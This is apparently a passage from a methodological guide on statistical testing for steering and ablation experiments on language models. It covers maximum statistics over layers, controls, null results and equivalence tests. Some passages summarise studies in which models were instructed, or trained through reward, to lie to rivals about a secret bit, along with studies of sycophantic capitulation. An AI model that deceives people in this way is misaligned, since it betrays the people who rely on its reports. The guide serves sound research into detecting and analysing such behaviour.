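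Brain-imaging researchers have long used this test, with points in the brain in place of layers. *Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity* advises building the distribution of maxima from both tails when the test is two-sided, and warns that this is easy to get wrong in code.

### A common scale for the layers

Step 3 matters because random directions have larger effects at some layers than at others. In the earlier example, control effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 points at the 28 quiet layers and 4 points at the four fragile ones. Without standardisation, nearly nine in ten of the controls' maxima would come from the fragile layers, and 5% of all maxima would exceed 8.9 points, so a drop at a quiet layer would have to be about 18 standard deviations to pass. With standardisation, the threshold is 2.95 standard deviations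 at every layer, which is about 1.5 points at a quiet layer and 11.8 at a fragile one.

A test that uses the maximum raw effect across layers still has the right overall false positive rate, but it has little power at quiet layers, where random directions have small effects. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, therefore recommend statistics such as t, whose null distribution does not depend on the scale of the measurement. They also criticise early brain-imaging methods that pooled null values over space.

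Including the target in m and s puts it on the same footing as the controls.

### Keeping the correlation between layers

If a direction has similar effects at neighbouring layers, a sweep offers fewer than 32 separate chances, and the maximum-statistic test takes this into account automatically. For normally distributed effects with the same correlation between every pair of layers, the threshold for a large number of control sweeps is:

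| Correlation between layers | Threshold in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.95 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.6 |

Bonferroni's threshold stays at about 2.95 in every row. The advantage is small unless the correlation is strong.

The controls' results must be correlated across layers in the same way as the target's. If the researcher tests one vector v at all layers, each control should also be one vector used at all layers. If the researcher computes a separate target vₗ at each layer l, targets at neighbouring layers usually resemble one another, but independent random draws would not. The researcher can instead draw one random orthogonal matrix Q for each control and use uₗ = Qvₗ at each layer. This randomizes the targets' directions but keeps the angle between every pair of them. For label-shuffled controls, the researcher should apply the same label swaps at every layer.

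If the control directions were drawn independently at each layer, they would have more separate chances of a high peak than the target does, so the test would usually be too strict.

### Demographic identity in Mistral-7B

In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) applied a maximum statistic to a sweep over 32 candidate layers. Robbani tested whether Mistral-7B uses information about a person's demographic group when it predicts that person's answer to a survey question. One layer at a time, Robbani replaced the outputs of all 32 attention heads, at the token that identified the group, with the outputs from a prompt about a different group. The score was how far the model's predicted answers moved towards the second group's real answers.

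Robbani's control was the same replacement at a randomly chosen layer, so the test shows whether a given layer matters more than a typical one. It does not show whether the inserted activations do more than a random direction would. The random layer may itself matter, which would hide part of the effect, but testing the shifts against zero instead changed none of the conclusions.

For each layer, Robbani computed a t statistic, the average difference between the shift at that layer and the control's shift, divided by its standard error. To build the null distribution, Robbani gave each test item a random sign, used that sign at all 32 layers, recomputed the 32 t statistics and kept the largest. Using the same sign throughout preserved the correlation between layers. For three of the six kinds of group, the layer with the largest average shift failed the test:

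| Groups defined by | Layers with the largest shifts | Layer that passed | Corrected p, by item | Best corrected p, by pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion and party | 11 and 12 | 8 | 0.0355 | 0.210 |
| Race and religion | 7 and 10 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.122 |
| Education and income | Largest shift in the study | None | 0.1425 | 0.822 |

In the second row, layer 1 passed with a shift of only 0.0010 because its shift was more consistent than those at layers 7 and 10, which were 0.0030 and 0.0026. A researcher who reported the layer with the largest shift would not have chosen layer 1.

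Even the layers that passed are weak evidence. Each kind of group had 240 items, but these came from only 12 pairs of groups with 20 questions each, and items from the same pair tend to give similar results. When Robbani flipped the signs of whole pairs, using all 4,096 possible combinations, no kind of group passed. The smallest corrected p-value was 0.066, for groups defined by race and political ideology.

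For the same groups, Robbani also tested layer 11 alone, which a separate analysis of how the model's activations arrange the groups had singled out. The t statistic was 3.22 in both tests because layer 11 was also the best layer in the sweep. Without the search, the p-value was 0.0020, which remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests at layers named beforehand. The search multiplied the p-value by about 33, slightly more than Bonferroni's factor of 32, so correlation between the layers did not reduce the correction here.

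### A null distribution of maxima over features

The same idea works for other kinds of search. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, searched about 32,000 features at one layer of Qwen3-1.7B for those most active when the model discusses its own mind. They compared each feature's average activation in 1,633 introspective answers with its average in 1,994 answers to practical requests, such as a request for a recipe. The largest difference was 31.55.

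They then shuffled the answers between the groups 200 times and recorded the largest difference over all features each time. These maxima averaged 1.43, with 95% of them between 0.60 and 3.34, and none reached the observed 31.55. The p-value is therefore 1/201, or just under 0.005. The test takes the maximum over features rather than layers, and it measures differences in activation rather than effects of steering. It also rejects only a weak hypothesis, since few people would expect introspective answers and recipes to activate every feature equally.

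Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used raw differences because their standardised scores were larger under shuffled labels than under the real ones. To standardise, they divided each difference by the spread across features within one shuffle. Shuffling makes all the differences small, so it shrinks that spread too. Step 3 avoids this problem by dividing by the spread across controls, separately at each layer.

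### Choosing the layer without a search

Researchers don't need to correct for testing many layers if they fix one layer in advance, for example with a rule such as "two-thirds of the way through the model". They can also combine the layers into one number, such as the average effect over the middle third. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) does this to detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. Its method trains probes to separate those questions from similar unseen ones, then takes a weighted sum of the probes' accuracies over all layers, with weights that add up to zero.

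Braun had first considered the largest gap, over all layers, between a probe's accuracy and a baseline accuracy computed from the questions' wording. In simulations with no memorisation, this maximum gave false positives 3% of the time when the baseline used 96 features and 99% of the time when it used 1,200. The larger feature set lowered the baseline's accuracy, which widened the gap at every layer. A test based on a maximum corrects for the search over layers but not for this kind of bias. The baseline cancels out in the weighted sum, which had a false positive rate of at most 2.5% in the same simulations.

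Another option is to choose the layer using some of the data and measure the effect on the rest, which gives a less inflated estimate of the effect's size. Robbani also searched 1,024 attention heads for the one whose activations best reflected the differences between groups' real opinions. For groups defined by race and religion, the best head correlated at 0.45 with the survey data. When Robbani chose the head using part of the data and scored it on the rest, the correlation was between 0.21 and 0.32.

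A comparison with random directions can still be unfair when the layer is chosen on separate prompts, because any random direction has a larger effect at some layers than at others, and those differences persist on new prompts. Suppose a researcher uses half of the prompts to pick the best of 32 layers for a direction v, then compares v with 19 random directions at that layer on the other half. If the layers are alike and independent and the prompts add little noise, v's effect is the largest of 32, while each control has only one effect. Even if v is no better than a random direction, it has a 32/51 chance of having the largest of these 51 effects, so it would reach p = 0.05 about 63% of the time.

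The researcher should find each control's best layer on the first half of the prompts and score the control at that layer on the second half, as with the target. In Raj's experiments, the controls used the layer and coefficient that Raj had tuned for the target. Testing on new prompts removed the effect of luck in the tuning prompts, but some of the targets' advantage may still have come from the tuning, since the controls were not tuned.

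Choosing the layer using directions other than the ones being tested avoids this problem. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, audited steering and three other findings in 17 models from five families. In the main steering experiment, they divided 24 concepts, such as Paris and freedom, into four groups. They used three of the groups to choose the best combination from three layers and five strengths, then tested the fourth group with that combination.

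A concept passed if its direction made its own words more likely relative to those of a contrasting concept, the contrasting direction did the reverse, and random directions did neither. The table compares the pass rates with those at a hand-picked setting, two-thirds of the way through the model with an added vector as long as the activation:

| Qwen3 model | Setting chosen on other concepts | Hand-picked setting |
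|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 1.7B | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 4B | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| 8B | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 14B | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The two columns come from different pipelines, so the individual figures are not directly comparable. Still, larger models appear harder to steer in the hand-picked column, and this pattern largely disappears in the other. Every model did best at about 80% of its depth, so the hand-picked layer was too early for all of them. Fixing a layer in advance keeps the test valid, but a poor choice can hide a real effect.

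Stored activations can also guide the choice of layer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranks layers by d′, a measure of how well the activations for the two sets of examples separate. For one way of building the steering vector, testing only the three top-ranked layers recovered a median of 99% of the improvement from the best layer in a full sweep. The ranking was least reliable for vectors built from the last token alone.

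### Strength, token position, metric and model

Wu and colleagues describe any single steering result as a point on two hidden axes, layer and strength. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) selects the layer and the range of strengths together, because how strongly a researcher can steer before the text breaks down depends on the layer. It bases this choice on the average over 20 subject areas instead of choosing separate settings for each area.

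*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a sweep over ten depths, six ways of computing the direction and six strengths, which makes 360 settings for each model and concept. If a study reported the best of these, Bonferroni's correction would require 7,199 controls at every setting. Deciding which layers to include can also be a hidden choice. An earlier version of *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) recommended leaving out the first and last layers when taking a maximum. That recommendation came from the same results it was meant to improve, so the later version retests it on new prompt formats.

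*Mega‐analysis methods in ENIGMA*, a guide to combining brain-imaging studies, recommends that a correction for multiple testing cover the different measurements and hypotheses as well as the locations. Jiang, for example, corrected for eight tests, which covered two tasks, two models and two kinds of control.

The maximum-statistic test extends to all of these choices. Suppose a researcher tries 32 layers, three strengths and two token positions, and scores each output in two ways. That makes 192 runs and 384 effects. The researcher puts each control through the same 192 runs, standardises each of the 384 effects across directions, and uses each direction's largest z as its result for the whole search. Nineteen controls can still give p = 0.05, but they require 3,648 runs. If the search covers several models, the researcher can pair the first control in one model with the first in another,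 and so on, because the draws are independent.

This works only if the researcher can list every choice and repeat it for the controls. Often some choices were informal, such as dropping a metric that looked noisy or rewriting the prompts after a disappointing first run, and no formula can count them. In that case, the researcher has to write down one complete setting and test it once against new controls, on new prompts and preferably with a direction rebuilt from new examples. However, if the rebuilt direction is nearly identical to the old one, it will keep any advantage the old one gained from the search.

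## Reading a significant result and a null result

A small p-value against random directions means that few such directions change the behaviour as much as v does. This ranking alone does not show that the effect belongs to a particular concept or that the model relies on that concept, though many papers conclude one or the other. When v does no better than its controls, papers may conclude that the model does not use the concept, but this also requires further evidence.

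### Four claims that need different evidence

| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| v has a larger effect than random directions | A rank-based test at a matched dose, corrected for any search over layers |
| The effect is specific to the named concept | Controls that share v's construction but not its concept, and test cases where rival explanations predict different behaviour |
| The model needs the information | An intervention that verifiably removes the information, compared with a random removal of the same size |
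| The model uses the information in ordinary operation | Edits that stay within the range of activations the model itself produces and change the output as the information predicts |

Luo and colleagues tested the specificity of their anti-sycophancy direction, which should help a model correct a mistaken user without making it contradict a user who is correct. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt with a mistaken user and one with a correct user. They scored two models in two ways, giving four cases. With mistaken users, steering raised the score of the correct answer in all four cases, but with correct users it lowered that score in three of them. A study with only mistaken users would have reported four successes, three of which look more like a general tendency to disagree. Random controls would not reveal this, because a direction for disagreement could easily have a larger effect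 than all of them. Even in the fourth case, steering raised the score without increasing the number of mistaken users whom the model answered correctly, which went from 51 to 50 of 64.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gave language models a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Strongly steering an instructed Gemma-2-9B at layer 24, along a direction fitted to read the bit, made it always answer 1 to rivals. It therefore told them the truth every time the bit was 1 and lied every time it was 0. Testing only trials where the bit was 1 would have made the direction appear to restore honesty.

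A direction can also be very accurate for reading information from activations but have little effect on behaviour when used for steering. In a Gemma model that had learned through reward to deceive rivals, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation read the bit perfectly, but steering along the probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at strengths up to 1.35 times the typical activation length.

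Ordinary use is the hardest claim to establish, because adding or removing a vector can put the model in a state it never enters by itself. One remedy is to copy in an activation from another prompt. Jiang did this near the end of a pretrained Mamba model and recovered 97.5% of the difference in the correct answer's logit on the parity task. This shows that the whole activation carries the information, but not that v does. To test v, a researcher can copy only the component along v from an activation h₂ on the other prompt:

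h' = h + ((h₂ − h)·v)v.

This edit keeps the reading along v within its normal range, but its combination with the rest of h may still be unusual. Jiang cites a finding by Makelov and colleagues that editing a subspace can produce the expected output through a normally dormant pathway. The evidence that the model ordinarily uses v is therefore stronger if natural variation along v also predicts the behaviour on unedited prompts.

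### Ablation can leave the information in place

Researchers often read a large loss of accuracy after ablation as evidence that the model needs the information, and no loss as evidence that it does not. Both readings assume that the ablation removed the information. Jiang tested this by training a new probe on the ablated activations.

The main experiments used four-layer models of five architectures, with d = 128 and four training runs each. The models tracked parity, the depth of nested brackets (the Dyck task) or the running product of permutations of three objects. For bracket depth in a transformer, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before the ablation and after refitting. For parity in Mamba, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. In 58 of 60 combinations of task, architecture and training run, the refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. Accuracy also recovered when Jiang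 deleted every direction the original probe used.

A model with two coordinates shows how this can happen. Suppose y is 0 or 1 and the activation stores it twice, as h = (y, y). The probe happens to use the first coordinate, so v = (1, 0), and ablation gives h' = (0, y). The original probe no longer works, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. The effect on behaviour depends on which coordinate the later layers use:

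- If they use the first, accuracy collapses although y is still available.
- If they use the second, accuracy stays the same although the model may need y.

Neither result shows whether the model could do the task without y.

The problem is less severe for a direction v computed by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. Ablating v makes the two averages equal at that layer, so a linear probe trained on the same examples can no longer reduce its loss by using the activations. The averages may still differ on new prompts or at later layers, so it is still worth refitting a probe.

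### Removing everything a linear probe can read

Jiang then removed probe directions one after another, as in *Amnesic Probing*, until no new probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 directions were gone. Deleting the resulting subspace while the model ran gave these losses, as percentages of the accuracy above chance:

| Task and model | 32 probe directions | 32 random directions | All probe directions found | Equal number of random directions |
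|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 51.6 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 0.1 |
| Parity, Mamba | 36.8 | 0.0 | 46.4 | 0.0 |
| Permutations, transformer | 49.1 | 0.4 | 96.8 | 3.9 |
| Bracket depth, transformer | 82.9 | 3.8 | 93.2 | 58.6 |
| Bracket depth, Mamba | 56.4 | 3.2 | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| Bracket depth, LSTM | 57.1 | 28.1 | 85.7 | 63.1 |
| Bracket depth, GRU | 72.6 | 14.0 | 90.4 | 64.1 |

(LSTM and GRU are older recurrent architectures.)

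On parity and permutations, deleting the whole subspace reverses the conclusion from deleting one direction. Jiang reports that deleting a single probe direction reduced performance by at most 4.9% across architectures and sequence lengths, although the energy-matched comparison gave 19% and 32% for parity. Deleting the whole subspace reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations. The contrast is sharpest in the pretrained Mamba-130M on parity, where deleting one direction reduced performance by 0.02% and deleting up to 256 reduced it by 89%, compared with 1.3% for random subspaces of the same size.

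The random subspaces matched the number of directions but not the variance removed, so some of the gap could come from that difference in variance. The difference is unlikely to explain the parity results. A random 96-dimensional subspace of the 128-dimensional space contains, on average, three-quarters of an activation's squared length, and deleting one reduced the transformer's performance by only 0.1%.

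For bracket depth, by contrast, the procedure always reached its limit of 100 directions. Deleting 100 random directions caused a loss of up to 64%, so a loss of 90% is much less impressive than it seems. With 32 directions, the gap between targeted and random removal is clear for the transformer and Mamba, and less clear for the LSTM and GRU. Studies should compare the two at several sizes, including some at which random removal does little harm.

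The choice of layer can also change the result. On bracket depth, probes reached 100% accuracy at two to four consecutive layers, so the "best" layer differed between training runs for no important reason. In the small Mamba model, ablating the probe direction reduced performance by 12% to 14% at one of the tied layers and had no effect at the next. Averaging over runs would have made this difference between layers look like variation between models. Jiang breaks such ties by taking the earliest layer whose probe accuracy is within half a percentage point of the best.

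Even without ties, the layer with the most accurate probe may not be the most sensitive to ablation. In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained transformer, the most accurate probe for bracket depth was at layer 11, but ablation did the most damage at layer 7.

Jiang states several limits. The procedure removes only what a linear probe can read, so the information may survive in a nonlinear form. In the pretrained models, probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases, so complete removal might have reduced performance more. Results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 40 points on the 46.4% for parity in Mamba. A large drop in performance shows that the model cannot do the task without the deleted directions, but not that the computation happens in them. The largest model in which Jiang deleted whole subspaces had about 160 million parameters, so how well these results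 apply to much larger models is uncertain.

### When the target does no better than random

A null result has at least four possible explanations: the test had too little power, the intervention left the information in place, later layers compensated, or the information has no role in the behaviour.

**Low power.** Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, studied models that abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They looked for a direction that separates these cases from those in which the model holds firm. Their measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of capitulation scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen case of holding firm. Chance is 0.5, and they required at least 0.70. They then ablated three directions and measured the change in the rate of switching to a wrong answer:

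| Model | AUROC | Change (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that only the first ablation had an effect. The interval for Llama supports this because it excludes a fall of 4.8 points, but the interval for the smaller Qwen model does not exclude a fall of that size. The two Qwen estimates differ by 2.7 points, and the intervals imply a standard error of about 2.7 for that difference, so the data do not show that the ablation worked better in the larger Qwen model.

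Jayabahu ablated the direction fitted to read the secret bit, and the model's behaviour did not change. But a new probe still recovered the bit perfectly, so the ablation had not removed the information, and the null result doesn't show whether the model needs it. Jayabahu then removed two, four and eight directions, and scored each new probe by max(A, 1 − A), where A is its AUROC. With this score, a probe that ranks the examples backwards also counts as evidence that the information remains.

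| Directions removed | Score at layer 24 | Score at layer 32 | 95th percentile with shuffled labels, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.576 |
| 2 | 0.939 | 0.600 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 0.913 | 0.591 | 0.576 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.608 | 0.581 |

The threshold in the last column is close to 0.58, not 0.50, because max(A, 1 − A) can never be below one half. When there is no information, A has a standard error of

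√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12n₁n₂)),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of test examples in the two classes. Jayabahu scored 180 examples. If the classes were equal, the standard error was 0.043, the average score would be about 0.53 by chance, and 5% of scores would exceed 0.58. A researcher who expected exactly 0.50 would find leftover information after every removal, however thorough.

Two results at layer 32 met the preset tolerance of 0.600, but both exceeded the threshold from shuffled labels. The model still answered allies truthfully at least 99.8% of the time, even though little of the bit remained linearly readable at that layer. This hints that the model does not need the bit in linearly readable form, but Jayabahu rightly draws no conclusion about whether the model uses it.

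**Compensation.** Later layers may rebuild the ablated information from other tokens or other components of the activation, which is why Jalal-Kamali ablated at all 80 layers. Removing a single component can also be misleading. In Jiang's transformers, all four first-layer attention heads contributed nearly the same information about brackets, so no single head was necessary. To check for compensation, a researcher can refit the probe at the ablated layer and at each later one. If the probe's accuracy recovers at later layers, the ablation has to cover those layers too.

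A null result is evidence that the removed information plays **no role** if the test had enough power and new probes cannot recover that information at the ablated layer or any later one. One of Jiang's four Mamba runs on parity comes close to meeting these conditions. Removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 0.514, where chance is 0.5, but the model still solved the task. It evidently did not need a linearly readable parity value at that layer, though it may have kept the value in another form.

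### Positive controls

A positive control is a direction that researchers have good reason to expect will work, and they test it in the same way as v. If the positive control fails, a null result for v is little evidence that v has no effect.

After their anti-sycophancy direction had failed, Luo and colleagues tested directions that should make a model continue English text in French. For comparison, they also tested "detox" directions, meant to reduce toxic language. The test kept its two requirements, on the average effect and on the items that responded worst, with the 26th-lowest of 512 effects now standing for the latter:

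| Model | Direction | Average effect | 26th-lowest effect | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | French | 12.5 | 7.17 | Yes |
| Qwen3-14B | Detox | 1.12 | −0.285 | No |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | French | 1.23 | 0.534 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Detox | 2.65 | 0.611 | Yes |

The French directions show that a direction can pass the full test, including the requirement on the worst items, but the earlier test had only 128 items, so they don't show that it was sensitive enough. Luo and colleagues also found that none of the three passes would hold under a small assumed violation of exchangeability.

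A graded positive control gives more information about power. Luo and colleagues built directions with a known cosine t to the gradient of the behavioural score:

v(t) = tg + √(1 − t²) n,

where g is the gradient scaled to length one and n is a random unit vector at right angles to it. As t rose from 0.02 to 0.20, the average effect rose from 1.70 to 4.27. Only directions with t = 0.20 beat the 95th percentile of all three families of controls. The anti-sycophancy direction itself had a cosine of 0.154 with the gradient, so this test would probably have missed an artificial direction as good as the real one. The isotropic controls alone were much easier to beat: an artificial direction exceeded the largest of them once t reached a value between 0.05 and 0.07.

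An easy positive control can give false reassurance. Aamir and Bin Adil used a direction that separates conversations in which the user objects from those in which the user does not. It reached an AUROC of 1.000 in all eight of their models, which shows that the code works. But the two kinds of conversation contain visibly different text, so perfect separation is little evidence that the method has the power to find a subtle direction. The control also doesn't test whether their ablation could change behaviour.

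### Checking that the controls were live

Random directions usually serve as a negative control, which should leave the behaviour unchanged. An intervention that never ran, or ran at the wrong place, would also leave it unchanged. Jalal-Kamali's random ablation changed most responses but barely changed the rate of sidestepping. The model always chose its most probable next token, so an inactive intervention would have produced identical text, and the changed responses therefore show that the ablation was active. Ablating the target direction changed every response. In the first half of the data, it stopped 14 prompts from producing a sidestepped request and made 2 others produce one (p = 0.004). In the second half, the counts were 18 and 0 (p = 0.0000076). These p-values account for variation between prompts, not between directions.

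Changed wording is weak evidence that a control intervention was as strong as the one being tested, because tiny numerical differences can alter a model's text. Aamir and Bin Adil found that storing numbers at lower precision changed the verdict on about one conversation in ten. Researchers should therefore also report how much each control removed from the activations, or how far it changed the output probabilities.

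The probe and the intervention must also act on the same vector. Jiang notes that each block in a common implementation of Mamba returns two vectors whose sum is the residual stream. A researcher who stores only one of them gets the activation from one block earlier, which differs from the correct vector by about 31% of its length in the middle of the model and by over 90% at either end.

As their negative control, Aamir and Bin Adil ablated the direction from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had failed their entry requirement. Besides having a wide interval, this control comes from a different model, so it cannot show how Qwen2.5-7B responds to ablating an irrelevant direction. The direction also predicted capitulation better than directions from shuffled labels did, so it may not have been irrelevant. Ablating several random directions in Qwen2.5-7B would have tested that model's response more directly.

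### Arguing that an effect is absent

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that an effect is absent. An equivalence test can show that it is too small to matter:

1. Before seeing the results, choose a margin Δ, the smallest effect that would matter.
2. Test whether the effect is greater than −Δ and whether it is less than +Δ, each at the 5% level.
3. Conclude that any effect is smaller than the margin only if both tests succeed.

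This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests allows 5% in one tail.

Jayabahu used this method to compare models trained to deceive through reward with models instructed to deceive, in eight matched pairs, with an equivalence margin of 0.05. For the uncertainty of the models' answers to rivals, the average difference was −0.003, and the test supported equivalence (p < 0.000001). For the cosine between probe directions, the average difference was 0.021, with a 90% interval from −0.009 to 0.051, and the test did not support equivalence (p = 0.056). Because that interval includes zero and extends 0.001 past the margin, the data establish neither a difference nor equivalence on that measure.

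Only Llama's null result in the capitulation study passes this method with a margin of 4.8 points. Its 90% interval is roughly −1.5 to +4.3, while the smaller Qwen model's is roughly −5.5 to +1.3, which extends beyond the margin. The margin comes from the Qwen2.5-7B result, which is itself uncertain. With a margin of 2 points, neither model would pass.

To argue that v does no more than an average random direction, the researcher needs an interval for the difference between v's effect and the controls' average effect. The interval should include uncertainty from both the choice of prompts and the draw of random directions. Suppose v's effect has a standard error of 1 point from the choice of prompts, and the effects of 20 controls have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the two sources are independent, the difference has a standard error of √(1² + 3²/20) = 1.2 points, and its 90% interval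 extends about 2 points either way. For an observed difference of 0.5 points, the interval runs from about −1.5 to 2.5, which supports equivalence within a margin of 3 points but not within 2.

### A checklist for judging a paper

1. How many controls did the researchers run for each target, and how did they generate them? Fewer than 19 cannot give a one-sided p-value of 0.05 by ranking, and isotropic controls cannot show that an effect is specific to a concept.
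2. Did the target and controls have the same dose? For an ablation, look for the length or variance removed, not just the length of the unit vectors.
3. Did each layer have its own null distribution? If the paper pooled controls across layers, look for evidence that their effects were similar at each layer.
4. How many layers, strengths, scores and models did the researchers try, and did the controls go through the same search?
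5. How large is the effect in units of behaviour, and does its interval reflect variation between directions or only between prompts?
6. If the paper claims that the model needs the information, could a new probe still find it after the ablation?
7. If the paper claims that there is no effect, did a suitable positive control pass the same test, and does the interval exclude every effect large enough to matter?
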